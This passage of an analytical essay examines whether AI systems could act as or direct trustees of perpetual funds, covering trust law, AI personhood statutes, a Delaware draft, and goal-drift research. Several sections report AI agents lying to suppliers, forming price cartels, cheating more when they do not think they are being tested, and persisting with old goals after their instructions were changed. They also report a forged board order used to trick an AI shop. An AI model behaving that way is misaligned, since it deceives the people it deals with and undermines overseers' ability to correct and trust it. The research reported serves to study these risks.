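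Beneficiaries must be able to sue for losses. In 1887 the House of Lords held that trustees who had invested without ordinary prudence had to repay the trust's losses. An AI has no money of its own to repay losses. A court must also be able to remove a bad trustee and pass the property to a successor. A judge who wanted to stop an AI would have to give the order to whoever was running it.

A trust that named an AI as trustee would not necessarily fail. Under an old maxim, equity does not let a trust fail for want of a trustee, so a court would normally appoint a person or company instead. The replacement would owe the usual duties and might treat the settlor's wish for an AI to decide as a non-binding request.

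### Should the office stay human?

In *AI and trusteeship* (2025), Brown argues that under English law AI can assist a trustee but not become one, and that this should not change. Brown separates operational tasks, such as keeping accounts and calculating each beneficiary's share, from discretionary ones, such as deciding whether to sue a debtor or when to pay a beneficiary. The Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees appoint agents, but Brown reads it as assuming that they are legal persons who can bear responsibility. A trustee who relies on an AI therefore remains liable for the result.

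One of Brown's examples is a 1987 case about a company that owned a hotel in Torquay. A man entitled to 46/80ths of a trust's shares in the company asked the trustees to transfer his portion to him. It would have given him control of the company, which made it worth more than 46/80ths of the total value of the trust's shares. The court held that the trustees had to treat all the beneficiaries fairly, and the shares went on the open market.

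Brown considers such judgments beyond AI's current abilities. This is doubtful, because the extra value of a controlling stake is a standard consideration in valuing companies, and current AI models can recognise it. Brown's point about legal personality is stronger because it would hold however capable AI became.

Brown also argues that trust law depends on human conscience. But a trust company has no conscience, and the law still lets it be a trustee. Brown could reply that human directors make the company's decisions. If so, a trustee need not be human, but humans must ultimately make its decisions. A company managed by an AI alone would test that requirement.

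The opposing case comes mainly from company law. Directors, like trustees, are fiduciaries, meaning that the law requires them to act loyally for another person. *Artificial Fiduciaries* (Li 2024) proposes that AI systems sit on company boards as independent directors. Independent directors are supposed to monitor a company's managers, but they often owe their seats to those managers. Li argues that an AI could be truly independent, and proposes giving it duties of care and loyalty similar to a human director's.

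Resnick (2026) supports the proposal in *The Independence Illusion*, arguing that engineers can test and correct an AI's biases, while nobody can correct a friendship between directors. The argument also applies to trusts, where the people who check each other may be close too, as they are at the Hershey trust.

Li answers the point about conscience with an argument from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who held that society needs compassionate judgment rather than compassionate judges. On this view, an AI is fit for a role if it achieves the role's legal purpose. Li accepts that an AI's reasoning may be hard to inspect and that an AI "superdirector" might dominate its human colleagues, so Li wants humans and AI to serve together.

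Li and Brown disagree about reform far more than about present law. Li is calling on Delaware to change its rules, which Resnick notes currently require directors to be natural persons, meaning human beings. In the chapter *Trust Law and AI* (2024), Anselmo Reyes similarly argues that AI should be able to serve as trustee, even where the trustee has wide discretion. He would appoint human "protectors" to assist the AI and rely on contracts to deal with programming errors. Brown replies, correctly, that these measures would not make the AI a legal person, but this does not show that a legislature should refuse to make it one.

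Lawyers disagree about two narrower questions under present law: whether a trustee may delegate investment to an AI, and whether a company with no human owners can exist. Both matter to a founder who wants to get around the ban on AI trustees.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the Idaho and Utah measures prevent any government entity from recognising an AI as a legal person. If "government entity" includes the courts, a Utah judge could not accept an AI as trustee even if the judge found Li's arguments persuasive. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, has challenged the Utah law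 as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026.

More states are following. Tennessee's legislature had passed a similar bill by April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), and Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved one by 94 votes to 2. James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator announced a bill in September that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) count at least four states that had explicit prohibitions by November.

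The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further and would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include software that follows fixed rules, according to *Ohio House Bill 469*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. The bill would also deny AI legal rights as a spouse, manager or property owner, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*.

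The bar on owning property would change little for trusts, because an AI already cannot hold title. The bar on managing could matter more, since it might prevent an AI from running a company that serves as trustee. A human manager who took an AI's advice would presumably still comply.

In England the question is more open. In July 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, published a discussion paper that raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality but did not recommend it.

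### Ways to let an AI decide

A founder could appoint a human or a company as trustee and give the AI influence in some other way. The table compares five arrangements. The last two assume that the state would let such a company serve as trustee.

| Arrangement | Who holds title | Who decides | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI advises a human trustee | The trustee | The trustee, who may simply follow the AI | Normally the trustee |
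| A company is trustee, and its human manager must follow the AI | The company | The AI, unless the manager refuses | The company |
| A trust director uses an AI and instructs the trustee | The trustee | The director, or in practice the AI | Normally the director, but in some states perhaps nobody |
| A company with no owners follows the AI | The company | The AI | The company, as far as its own assets go |
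| Delaware's proposed AI company | The company | The AI | The company, and sometimes its owner |

#### An AI adviser

American trustees probably have more freedom to delegate than Brown thinks English trustees have. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law that most states have adopted, lets a trustee delegate investment decisions to an agent. The trustee must take reasonable care in choosing the agent, setting the limits of its authority and reviewing its work.

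Palkowski argues in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* that an AI can probably be such an agent, because the Act does not define "agent" or require one to be human. The trustee would have to study the system's past performance, specify what it may buy, and check its decisions regularly, especially after an update. Palkowski bases the argument on the absence of any statutory ban, not on a ruling that approved an AI agent.

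The Act's rules on delegation suit AI agents less well than human ones. A Pennsylvania court held in 2005 that a trustee who properly chooses, instructs and reviews an agent is not responsible for the agent's investment decisions. This is fair to beneficiaries when the agent is human, because they can sue an agent who fails to take the reasonable care the Act requires. They cannot sue an AI, so if the trustee had followed the three steps, the beneficiaries might have nobody to claim against.

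A court could close this gap by treating the software's supplier as the agent. It could also treat the AI as a tool and its mistakes as the trustee's own, which is close to Brown's position.

The main weakness of this arrangement for a founder is that the trustee can ignore the AI. The trust's terms could require the trustee to consult the AI, but a trustee who might be personally liable for following bad advice has good reason to overrule it.

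#### A company that must follow a simulated settlor

Murphy and David Hirsch, partners at the American law firm McGuireWoods, have proposed a stronger form of control. A settlor would train an AI on their emails, journals, social media posts and answers to hypothetical questions. After the settlor's death, the AI would predict what the settlor would have wanted in situations that the trust's terms do not cover.

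Murphy cites Joseph Pulitzer, who told his family to preserve his newspaper, *The World*, for motives higher than profit. After his death the paper began to lose money, and the trustees and courts had to guess whether he would still have wanted to keep it. A simulated Pulitzer could have given an opinion, as could a simulated Beryl Buck on spending her fortune outside Marin County.

Because the AI cannot be the trustee, a limited liability company (LLC) would serve instead. An LLC is a flexible kind of company whose owners are called members. A human would manage the LLC under an operating agreement that required the manager to follow the AI's directions.

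Wealthy families already use companies in this way. A private trust company, which acts as trustee for one family, is generally a corporation or an LLC, according to the National Association of Estate Planners and Councils. The LLC form is useful here because corporations need human directors, but other firms may have another legal person as manager (Rhee 2024, *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards*). An AI is not a legal person, so Murphy and Hirsch's plan still needs a human or a company between the AI and the trust.

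Murphy describes the human manager as a safeguard against the AI's errors. The manager can correct those errors only if they may refuse to follow the AI, but that power also lets them replace the founder's wishes with their own. The operating agreement would have to specify which errors justify a refusal.

The agreement also cannot reduce the company's duties to the beneficiaries, because they come from the trust. If the AI directs a breach of trust and the manager obeys, the beneficiaries can sue the company. They may recover little if the company has few assets of its own, since they would gain nothing from a payment out of the trust fund.

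Tax is another difficulty. Murphy warns that if the settlor keeps too much control through the AI, the trust's property might count as part of the settlor's taxable estate, which would defeat one of the main reasons for creating a dynasty trust. According to McGuireWoods, Murphy and Hirsch nevertheless concluded that a well-designed trust could apparently name such a program as a decision-maker under human oversight, though they questioned whether it should.

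#### An AI behind a trust director

In a directed trust, the trustee holds the property but someone else, called a trust director, has power over part of the work, such as choosing investments. Forty-seven American states allow this, according to *The Fiduciary Vacuum* (Erskine, 2026). Murphy suggests that an AI could be the director, or a trust protector, who has a more limited supervisory role.

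An AI's lack of legal personality is also an obstacle to making it a trust director. The Uniform Directed Trust Act, a model law from 2017, gives the director's powers to "a person other than a trustee". In a state that uses this wording, a founder would need a human or a company to serve as director and relay the AI's decisions.

The model law is meant to keep somebody accountable. The D.C. Council's (2023) explanation of a bill to adopt it notes that the Act does not reduce fiduciary duties overall, and that some party remains responsible for each part of the trust's administration. Other versions are less strict. Erskine reports that in many places the director need not be a fiduciary, while the trustee is excused for following the director's instructions.

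#### A company with no owners

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has described a way to remove the humans altogether. A founder sets up an LLC whose operating agreement commits it to carrying out a program's decisions. The founder, its only member, then withdraws. The company can still own property and make contracts, but nobody is left to overrule the program.

LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has gone without members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer argues that Bayern misreads the statutes and that courts should not allow this. Lynn LoPucki, another critic, thinks companies without members are possible but dangerous.

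Even if Bayern is right, an ownerless company would need permission to act as a trustee, and a state that licenses trust companies would have an obvious reason to refuse. A human would also have to found the company. Government Technology reported that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said an AI agent probably could not start an LLC itself because the state's rules require human involvement at several points.

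#### Delaware's proposed AI company

A draft Delaware bill from June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company", whose business an AI agent would openly run. The company could sue and be sued in its own name. It could also hold and sell property, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*.

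Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, though Jenkins (2026) expected it to be introduced in 2027. Experiments have already begun elsewhere. Quinn describes a San Francisco shop, open since April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff.

Unlike Bayern's company, Delaware's would always need exactly one member, either a human or a Delaware business entity. A human member's position would end at death, so a founder with long-term plans would choose an entity. The member could change the AI's design and training, and would have to appoint a new AI agent within 30 days if the company lost its old one. The founder's instructions would therefore last only as long as the member respected them.

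The member would also have to keep the company adequately funded. In return, the member would generally not be liable for the company's actions. Exceptions would include using the company for fraud and knowingly letting it do business outside its stated purpose.

One clause presumes that an AI agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, which would help anyone trying to hold an AI to account. According to Erskine, Delaware lets a settlor excuse trustees from liability for anything short of "willful misconduct". Without such a presumption, beneficiaries might struggle to prove that an AI acted wilfully.

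The draft would in principle let the company exist perpetually, but the trial programme would last only 30 months and each test at most 24. The company could not do banking business or have "trust" in its name. During the trial it could test its services only with organisations, which would seem to rule out acting as trustee for a family.

A founder might get round this by reversing the roles. An ordinary trustee could own a Delaware LLC that is the sole member of the AI company. The AI would manage the wealth inside the company, and the trustee could use the LLC to take money out or replace the AI.

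Supporters say the new form would increase accountability. Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, the head of the company Norm Ai, argued in Fortune (2026) that giving an AI a legal identity creates a clear party to sue for damages. That works only if the company can pay them, so the argument depends on the capital requirement. Hoel and Aguirre object that the plan would in practice give an AI the rights of a corporation. Jenkins notes that the legal scholar Ann Lipton doubts the protection for owners would hold up. In October 2026 the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

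In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties*, Rhee argues that nothing should run a firm unless the law can impose duties on it and hold it to account. This condition would apply equally to trusts.

### Who could enforce such a trust?

If an AI influenced a family trust, the beneficiaries could still sue the human or corporate trustee, and the attorney general could do the same for a charitable trust. A founder might use a non-charitable purpose trust to keep an AI running, but that kind of trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustee, and the attorney general does not enforce it.

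Crawford (2026) argues in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* that courts required trusts to have beneficiaries mainly so that somebody with a legal claim would watch the trustee. American law now permits trusts for pets, cryopreserved human remains and other purposes. Crawford thinks it most likely also permits trusts for the perpetual maintenance of AI companions, which are programs people talk to as friends or partners.

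An AI companion could not go to court if the trustee stopped paying for its servers. The Uniform Trust Code addresses this kind of problem by letting the settlor or a court appoint someone to enforce a purpose trust. The enforcer has to be able to sue, so an AI could not fill this role either. The Code's standard version limits most purpose trusts to 21 years, although some states allow longer.

Suppose a founder creates a purpose trust to maintain a digital likeness of himself, and tells the trustee to follow the likeness's advice. The AI would then influence how much the trustee spends on it. In a family trust, relatives who lost money as a result would have a reason to object. In this purpose trust, the only person with a right to object might be an enforcer the founder had chosen.

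Crawford would subject purpose trusts to stricter fiduciary duties and more oversight, and would limit how long they can last and how much property they can hold. These limits would prevent the trusts' wealth from compounding indefinitely.

Having beneficiaries does not guarantee enforcement either. Erskine describes a trust that combines several terms allowed in some states. A director who is not a fiduciary, and so owes no duty, controls the investments and leaves them to an AI. The trustee has a defence if it followed the director. The trust is also "silent", meaning that nobody has to tell the beneficiaries about it, so they do not know they have lost anything if the AI makes a disastrous investment.

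Erskine says this would be lawful in several jurisdictions but gives no example of a real trust with all these terms. The conclusion that nobody would be responsible is also slightly too strong, because a trustee might still be liable for wilful misconduct and the AI's supplier for breaking its contract. Even so, somebody would have to discover the loss before making either claim.

A founder who wants a fund to compound without interruption has reason to choose these terms, because beneficiaries who have never heard of a trust cannot ask it for money or go to court to end the accumulation. But they also cannot notice if the director, the supplier or the AI begins to drain it.

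## Would an AI trustee follow its mandate for centuries?

All of the legal arrangements above depend on the AI continuing to follow the founder's wishes. Human trustees often stop doing so. Some serve themselves, as managers of Ottoman cash waqfs did when they borrowed from the funds they managed. Others inherit a plan they do not believe in, as Jonathan Holdeen's children did. Even loyal trustees eventually forget what the founder meant. Beryl Buck's lawyer could still tell a court about her wishes 11 years after her death, but nobody who knew her will be alive in a century. In *The Fifth Inheritance*, the trusts lawyer Annino (2026) writes that when a founder dies, families lose context and judgment that legal documents often cannot capture.

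A small risk at each succession builds up. Suppose each trustee serves for 25 years, and each successor has a 90% chance of keeping to the founder's aims. If no trustee returns to those aims once a predecessor has dropped them, the eighth trustee, whose term ends after 200 years, has a 48% chance of still following them.

### The case for durable AI institutions

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could remove these losses. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. An institution run by such AIs would not depend on staff with private interests, and its managers would not age or die.

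A trust deed cannot cover questions its author never considered. Finnveden and colleagues would instead store the founder's goals in an AI that had spent a long time learning how to apply them to difficult cases. A computer can preserve such an AI exactly by keeping several copies, comparing them regularly and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of a particular error between checks, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, the chance falls to one in 100 million. Keeping the copies in different places prevents a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

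Perfect storage does not prevent value drift, a gradual change in the aims that the institution in fact pursues. An AI that manages a fund has to learn about the world, and what it learns might change its aims. For important or unfamiliar decisions, the institution could therefore use this procedure:

1. It starts a fresh copy of the stored AI, which has had no experience that could have changed its aims.
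2. It tells the copy only what the copy needs to know to judge the case.
3. It gives other fresh copies the same facts and arguments in a different order, to see whether the order affects the answer.
4. The copies discuss the case, and a majority vote settles any remaining disagreement.

Other AIs would do the daily work. The institution would often reset them to a state it had already tested, and AIs with less exposure to the work would supervise them. A supervisor might not understand every share purchase, but it could block one that would ruin the fund.

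Majority votes help only when the copies make different mistakes. If 11 copies are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single copy. Copies of a single AI have the same training, so shared mistakes are the greater danger.

### Faithful institutions and dominant ones

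The argument's main assumption is that somebody solves the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody had solved it when they wrote, but think a simpler version would be enough. The AIs need only human-level ability, and their values need only be close to the founder's. The institution could also use slow and expensive methods of checking them, because it could ban rival AIs that skipped the checks.

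A trust lacks the last of these advantages because it cannot ban its competitors. If a $10 million fund spent $100,000 a year on checks, its annual return would fall by one percentage point. The same spending would lower a $10 billion fund's return by only 0.001 percentage points, so large trusts could afford to be more careful than small ones.

Finnveden and colleagues make separate claims about faithfulness and dominance. A faithful institution pursues its goals competently until something outside stops it or its goals require it to stop. A dominant institution also has uncontested military and economic power, so nobody on Earth can stop it. They think a dominant institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's powers set it up. A trust could at most be faithful, because it would depend on a state to recognise its property. Their argument therefore supports the fourth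 condition for endless accumulation, that managers stay faithful, but does not show that a trust's property rights would survive.

An AI trustee would not age, but people could still replace it. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicated that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if people did not age. The economist Bryan Caplan, however, considered succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, and an ageless trustee might remove that source of change.

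The three are confident about storing instructions and about the power of a dominant institution, but less so about alignment and drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could almost entirely eliminate any internal drift it wanted to prevent, but they do not claim to have identified every possible cause of drift.

### Can an AI learn without changing its aims?

An AI that kept its goal in a separate file could learn anything without altering the goal, and error correction would be enough to protect it. People's values, however, seem to be mixed up with their habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, all of which change with experience. Today's language models are closer to people in this respect, because training adjusts the same set of numbers whether it teaches the model a fact or a way of behaving.

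Error correction ensures that a program runs properly, but the program can still learn something that changes its aims. The meaning of the founder's words can also shift. Suppose an AI from 1790 had to choose borrowers for Franklin's craftsmen's fund in 1890, when apprenticeship was dying out. It would first need to learn about factories, technical schools and wages, and whoever explained these things would influence its choice. Resetting an AI to a stored copy therefore becomes less useful as the copy gets older, because the copy must learn more before it can judge a case, which creates more chances for its aims to change.

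Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs of drift. A better-informed AI might contradict something the founder stated clearly. A less-informed copy, after hearing a fair summary, might be sure that the better-informed AI had broken a rule it was never meant to break. Or the answer might depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. If the institution could not resolve such a problem, it could choose a safe but mediocre option and avoid the information that caused the problem in future. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophical and technological progress. A trust could keep new ideas from its own AI, but it could not stop the rest of the world from changing, and a trustee unaware of those changes would invest badly.

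### Three mandates in a changed world

Some mandates require more interpretation by the trustee than others. Suppose three founders each leave $100 million to a separate charitable trust with an AI trustee. The first trust must pay $3 million a year to a town's hospital. The second must treat malaria in one country. The third must enlarge the fund for the good of future people. Investments earn 8% a year and prices rise by 3%. A century later, prices are 19 times as high, the hospital has merged with several others, and malaria has disappeared.

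| Mandate | When accumulation stops | Who resolves ambiguity | Risk of a literal reading | Risk of a flexible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a fixed sum | When payments use up the return, or a clause disposes of the surplus | The trustee for most questions, a court if the recipient disappears | The payment becomes trivial while the fund grows | The hospital gets far more than the founder chose to give |
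| Treat malaria | When treatment uses up the return, or the money moves to a purpose that does | A court, using its cy-près power | The trustee saves everything for patients who no longer exist | A series of small changes leads to an unrelated cause |
| Enlarge the fund for future good | Never, under its own terms | Mainly the trustee, unless somebody goes to court | The trustee never spends | The trustee's idea of "good" replaces the founder's |

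The fixed payment does not prevent accumulation, although it looks like the safest mandate. After 100 years, $3 million buys only what $156,000 did at the start, while the fund holds about $138 billion, or $7.2 billion at the original prices. If the trustee had raised the payment with inflation, the fund would still have reached $4.4 billion at those prices. At a steady return, $62 million would have been enough to make the inflation-adjusted payment forever, so the fund had a surplus from its first day, and the founder needed to say who should get it.

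The malaria trust may spend all its income while people are ill, then start accumulating it once malaria is gone, because a trustee that reads the terms literally would have nobody left to treat. A more flexible trustee might move from malaria to other tropical diseases, then to public health, then to economic development. Each step seems reasonable, but the founder might never have supported the last one. Fresh copies of the original AI could compare each proposal with the founder's stated aims as well as with the previous step, and a court could use their answers as evidence.

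They would be less help with the third mandate, because "future good" gives them little to compare a proposal with. An AI trained on the founder's writings could offer an opinion, but the founder never saw the world that opinion would be about. Annino worries that when such a system answers a family's question, nobody will feel free to disagree. If so, the opinion would have more influence than it deserved. The mandate also gives the trustee no reason to stop competing for surplus wealth.

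### Why a fixed mandate can still lead to hoarding

The amount a trust needs to fulfil its purpose can grow while it saves, as the National Fund's did. Suppose a trust has $100 million and must build a hospital that would cost $200 million today. If the fund grows by 5% a year and building costs rise by 2%, it can pay for the hospital after 24 years. If building costs also rise by 5%, it will never have enough, and a trustee who follows the deed will save for ever.

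A trustee can also hoard to be safe. Suppose a $100 million fund has a 1% chance of ever missing a promised payment, and each doubling of the fund halves that chance. The chance is then 0.1% at $1 billion and 0.01% at $10 billion. A trustee told to be 99% sure of making the payments can give away everything above $100 million, but one told to be as sure as possible has a reason to keep every dollar, because a larger fund is always slightly safer. Human boards have the same incentive, as the Hershey charity's emergency reserve suggests. The founder can prevent this hoarding by naming an acceptable level of risk and a use for any surplus.

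An AI might also start to treat saving as its purpose. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this danger "intrinsification", in which an AI permanently adopts a goal, such as making money, that was only a means to something else. They ran experiments to look for early signs of it.

### Experiments on goal drift

Arike and colleagues had four language models from 2024 manage shares for a fictional firm. They told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step of the simulation represented three months. The model received news stories and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the opposite goal, but none contained an order to change.

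They measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If a model put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Telling a model to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift substantially. With that instruction, the best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes.

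Another experiment resembled a trust that saves first and gives later. The instructions gave a model a final goal but told it to pursue a different one first. For example, the model might have to build up the firm's assets past a threshold, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its most polluting shares. All four models drifted more when the first phase lasted longer. Arike and colleagues found evidence that the models increasingly repeated the pattern of their earlier actions. This is a bad sign for a mandate to accumulate for a century and then spend, although the models tested are now old.

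Newer models did better at first. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with models released mostly in 2025. Over 30 steps, all of them except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift. They then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had each newer model take over with a full record of GPT-4o-mini's actions.

Many of the newer models inherited the drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. When they reasoned before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer test where the goal changed partway through, most models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the shares they had inherited.

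The problem of succession can therefore return when one AI replaces another. A founder could reduce the risk by giving each new AI the original mandate and the accounts but not its predecessor's reasoning. The new AI would still inherit the old investments and would sometimes need that reasoning to understand them.

An AI trustee can also be too persistent in following its original instructions. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their instructions to prioritize reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. A trustee that behaved like this would protect the founder's plan but might ignore a court's lawful change to it.

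### AI agents in business

A trustee also has to remain competent. Andon Labs tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses, some simulated and some real. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent's score is its final bank balance.

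In the original version from 2025, every model had runs that collapsed after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. The Decoder reported that this happened regardless of how much text the model could process at once. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the year with an average of $15,515, and the best models' performance did not decline over the year. Results are weaker on *MerchantBench*, which simulates a year of running an online shop with data on 98,843 real products. In 48 runs with eight models, the best combination of model and software ended with 27.3% of human participants' average net assets.

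Models that got good results did not always behave well. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models in the title lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once quoted a new supplier prices about 21% below what it had really paid and said they were its previous distributor's. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. When several agents competed at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it.

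These agents were following instructions to make as much money as possible. An AI trustee with a similar mandate might be loyal to the founder but dishonest with everyone else, which would expose the trust to lawsuits. However, GPT-6 Astra made the most money and never lied, so dishonesty was not necessary for success.

#### Real shops and cafés

Real businesses have been harder for AI agents than simulated ones. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a kiosk in its San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Anthropic gave Claude note-taking tools because the shop's full history would not fit into its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The first version lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a steep loss, according to The Decoder.

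For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and put another AI agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved, and the business became profitable, The Decoder reports. Supervision by a second AI may have helped, but its effect is hard to isolate because the models changed at the same time.

The system was still easy to deceive. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* tricked a similar machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Among other tactics, they forged a document in which the company's board suspended the AI manager's powers. An AI trustee would face better forgers with much more to gain, and it would have to reject fake court orders while still obeying real ones.

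The project led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave $21,000 to Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, to run a café in Stockholm. Mona arranged the electricity, the permits and the hiring. But about a month later the café had sold only $5,700 worth of goods and spent more than $16,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. The purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves, and an Andon Labs employee explained that Mona forgot old orders once they left its context window. By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

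Agents that choose their own business have struggled too. In early December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* listed 15 real businesses that AI agents had started, which together had made 12 sales and lost about $2,700. Many human start-ups also lose money at first, and a trustee can buy an index fund instead, so these results matter less for a trust than Mona's forgetfulness and the forged board decision. A trustee needs a reliable memory and has to know whose orders to obey.

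### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Nobody can train an AI trustee on the problems of the 2200s, so its training would have to carry over to situations its designers never imagined. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) provides some encouraging evidence from experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits.

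This suggests that a founder might do better to explain the reasons behind a trust than to supply a long list of correct decisions. But the results do not show that any method is reliable enough. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

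Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task.

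Recognising a test can also make a model perform worse. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. The model remembered the paper about the benchmark, suspected that suppliers' failures were part of the test, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

This weakens one part of the plan for durable institutions. Finnveden and colleagues would have AIs test copies of themselves in simulated situations. They argue that testers as capable as the AI being tested would notice, and could remove, any clue that gave the test away. They would also examine the AI's internal workings, a method that already works to some extent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic audit that used such tools. The tools linked the model's awareness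 of being tested to a specific choice it made in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic could detect the awareness, but cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the model would have behaved without it.

### What short tests can show about centuries

Short tests are a good way to rule out an AI, because an AI that loses track of its orders within months is unfit to run a fund for 200 years. Showing that an AI is fit takes far more evidence.

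If a founder wants an AI with at least a 95% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake for two centuries, the risk each year must be below about 0.026%. To be 95% confident of that, a tester would need to see about 11,700 trial years without a fatal mistake. Simulations make this affordable. A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so 11,700 of them would cost about $1.2 million.

But each of the 11,700 simulated years starts afresh, so the simulations cannot reveal a change that would take decades to build up in a trustee serving for 200 years. Resetting a real trustee every year would make the simulations more relevant, although the record it had to read would keep growing. The simulations would also reflect their designers' idea of what might happen, and a designer in 1790 would probably not have included the end of apprenticeship.

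The tests also cover only one model, and a fund would have to replace its model regularly to keep up with other investors. If it did so every two years, it would go through about 100 replacements in two centuries, compared with seven changes of human trustee in the earlier example. If each replacement carried a 1% chance of losing the founder's aims, the fund would have a 37% chance of keeping them for the full two centuries. To raise that to 90%, it would need to cut the risk to about 0.1% per replacement.

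Newer models are not always more trustworthy. Opus 5.5 stopped joining cartels but still lied to suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. A trust could avoid these risks by keeping one old model for questions about the founder's aims and using newer ones only to invest, but the old model would then have to check the work of far more capable systems.

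## What could stop such a fund, and should the law stop it?

Even a trustee that never forgot its founder's aims could lose the fund to a government. Some of Europe's largest perpetual landowners lost their land this way. After breaking with the Catholic Church in the 1530s, Henry VIII took the property of every monastery in England, then sold it because his officials could not manage so much. The monasteries had held about a third of the country's land, according to the researchers Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer, quoted in UnHerd (2017). In 1789 France's revolutionary government seized the Church's land, about 6.5% of the country, and auctioned it, according to Quartz's *Two centuries later, researchers say the French revolution was an act of radical privatization*. Better investment would not have saved the English monasteries or the French Church, because the new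 political order no longer accepted their right to the land.

### How long can a fund expect to survive?

If a fund has a constant yearly risk h of losing everything, its chance of lasting t years is

S(t) = e^(−ht)

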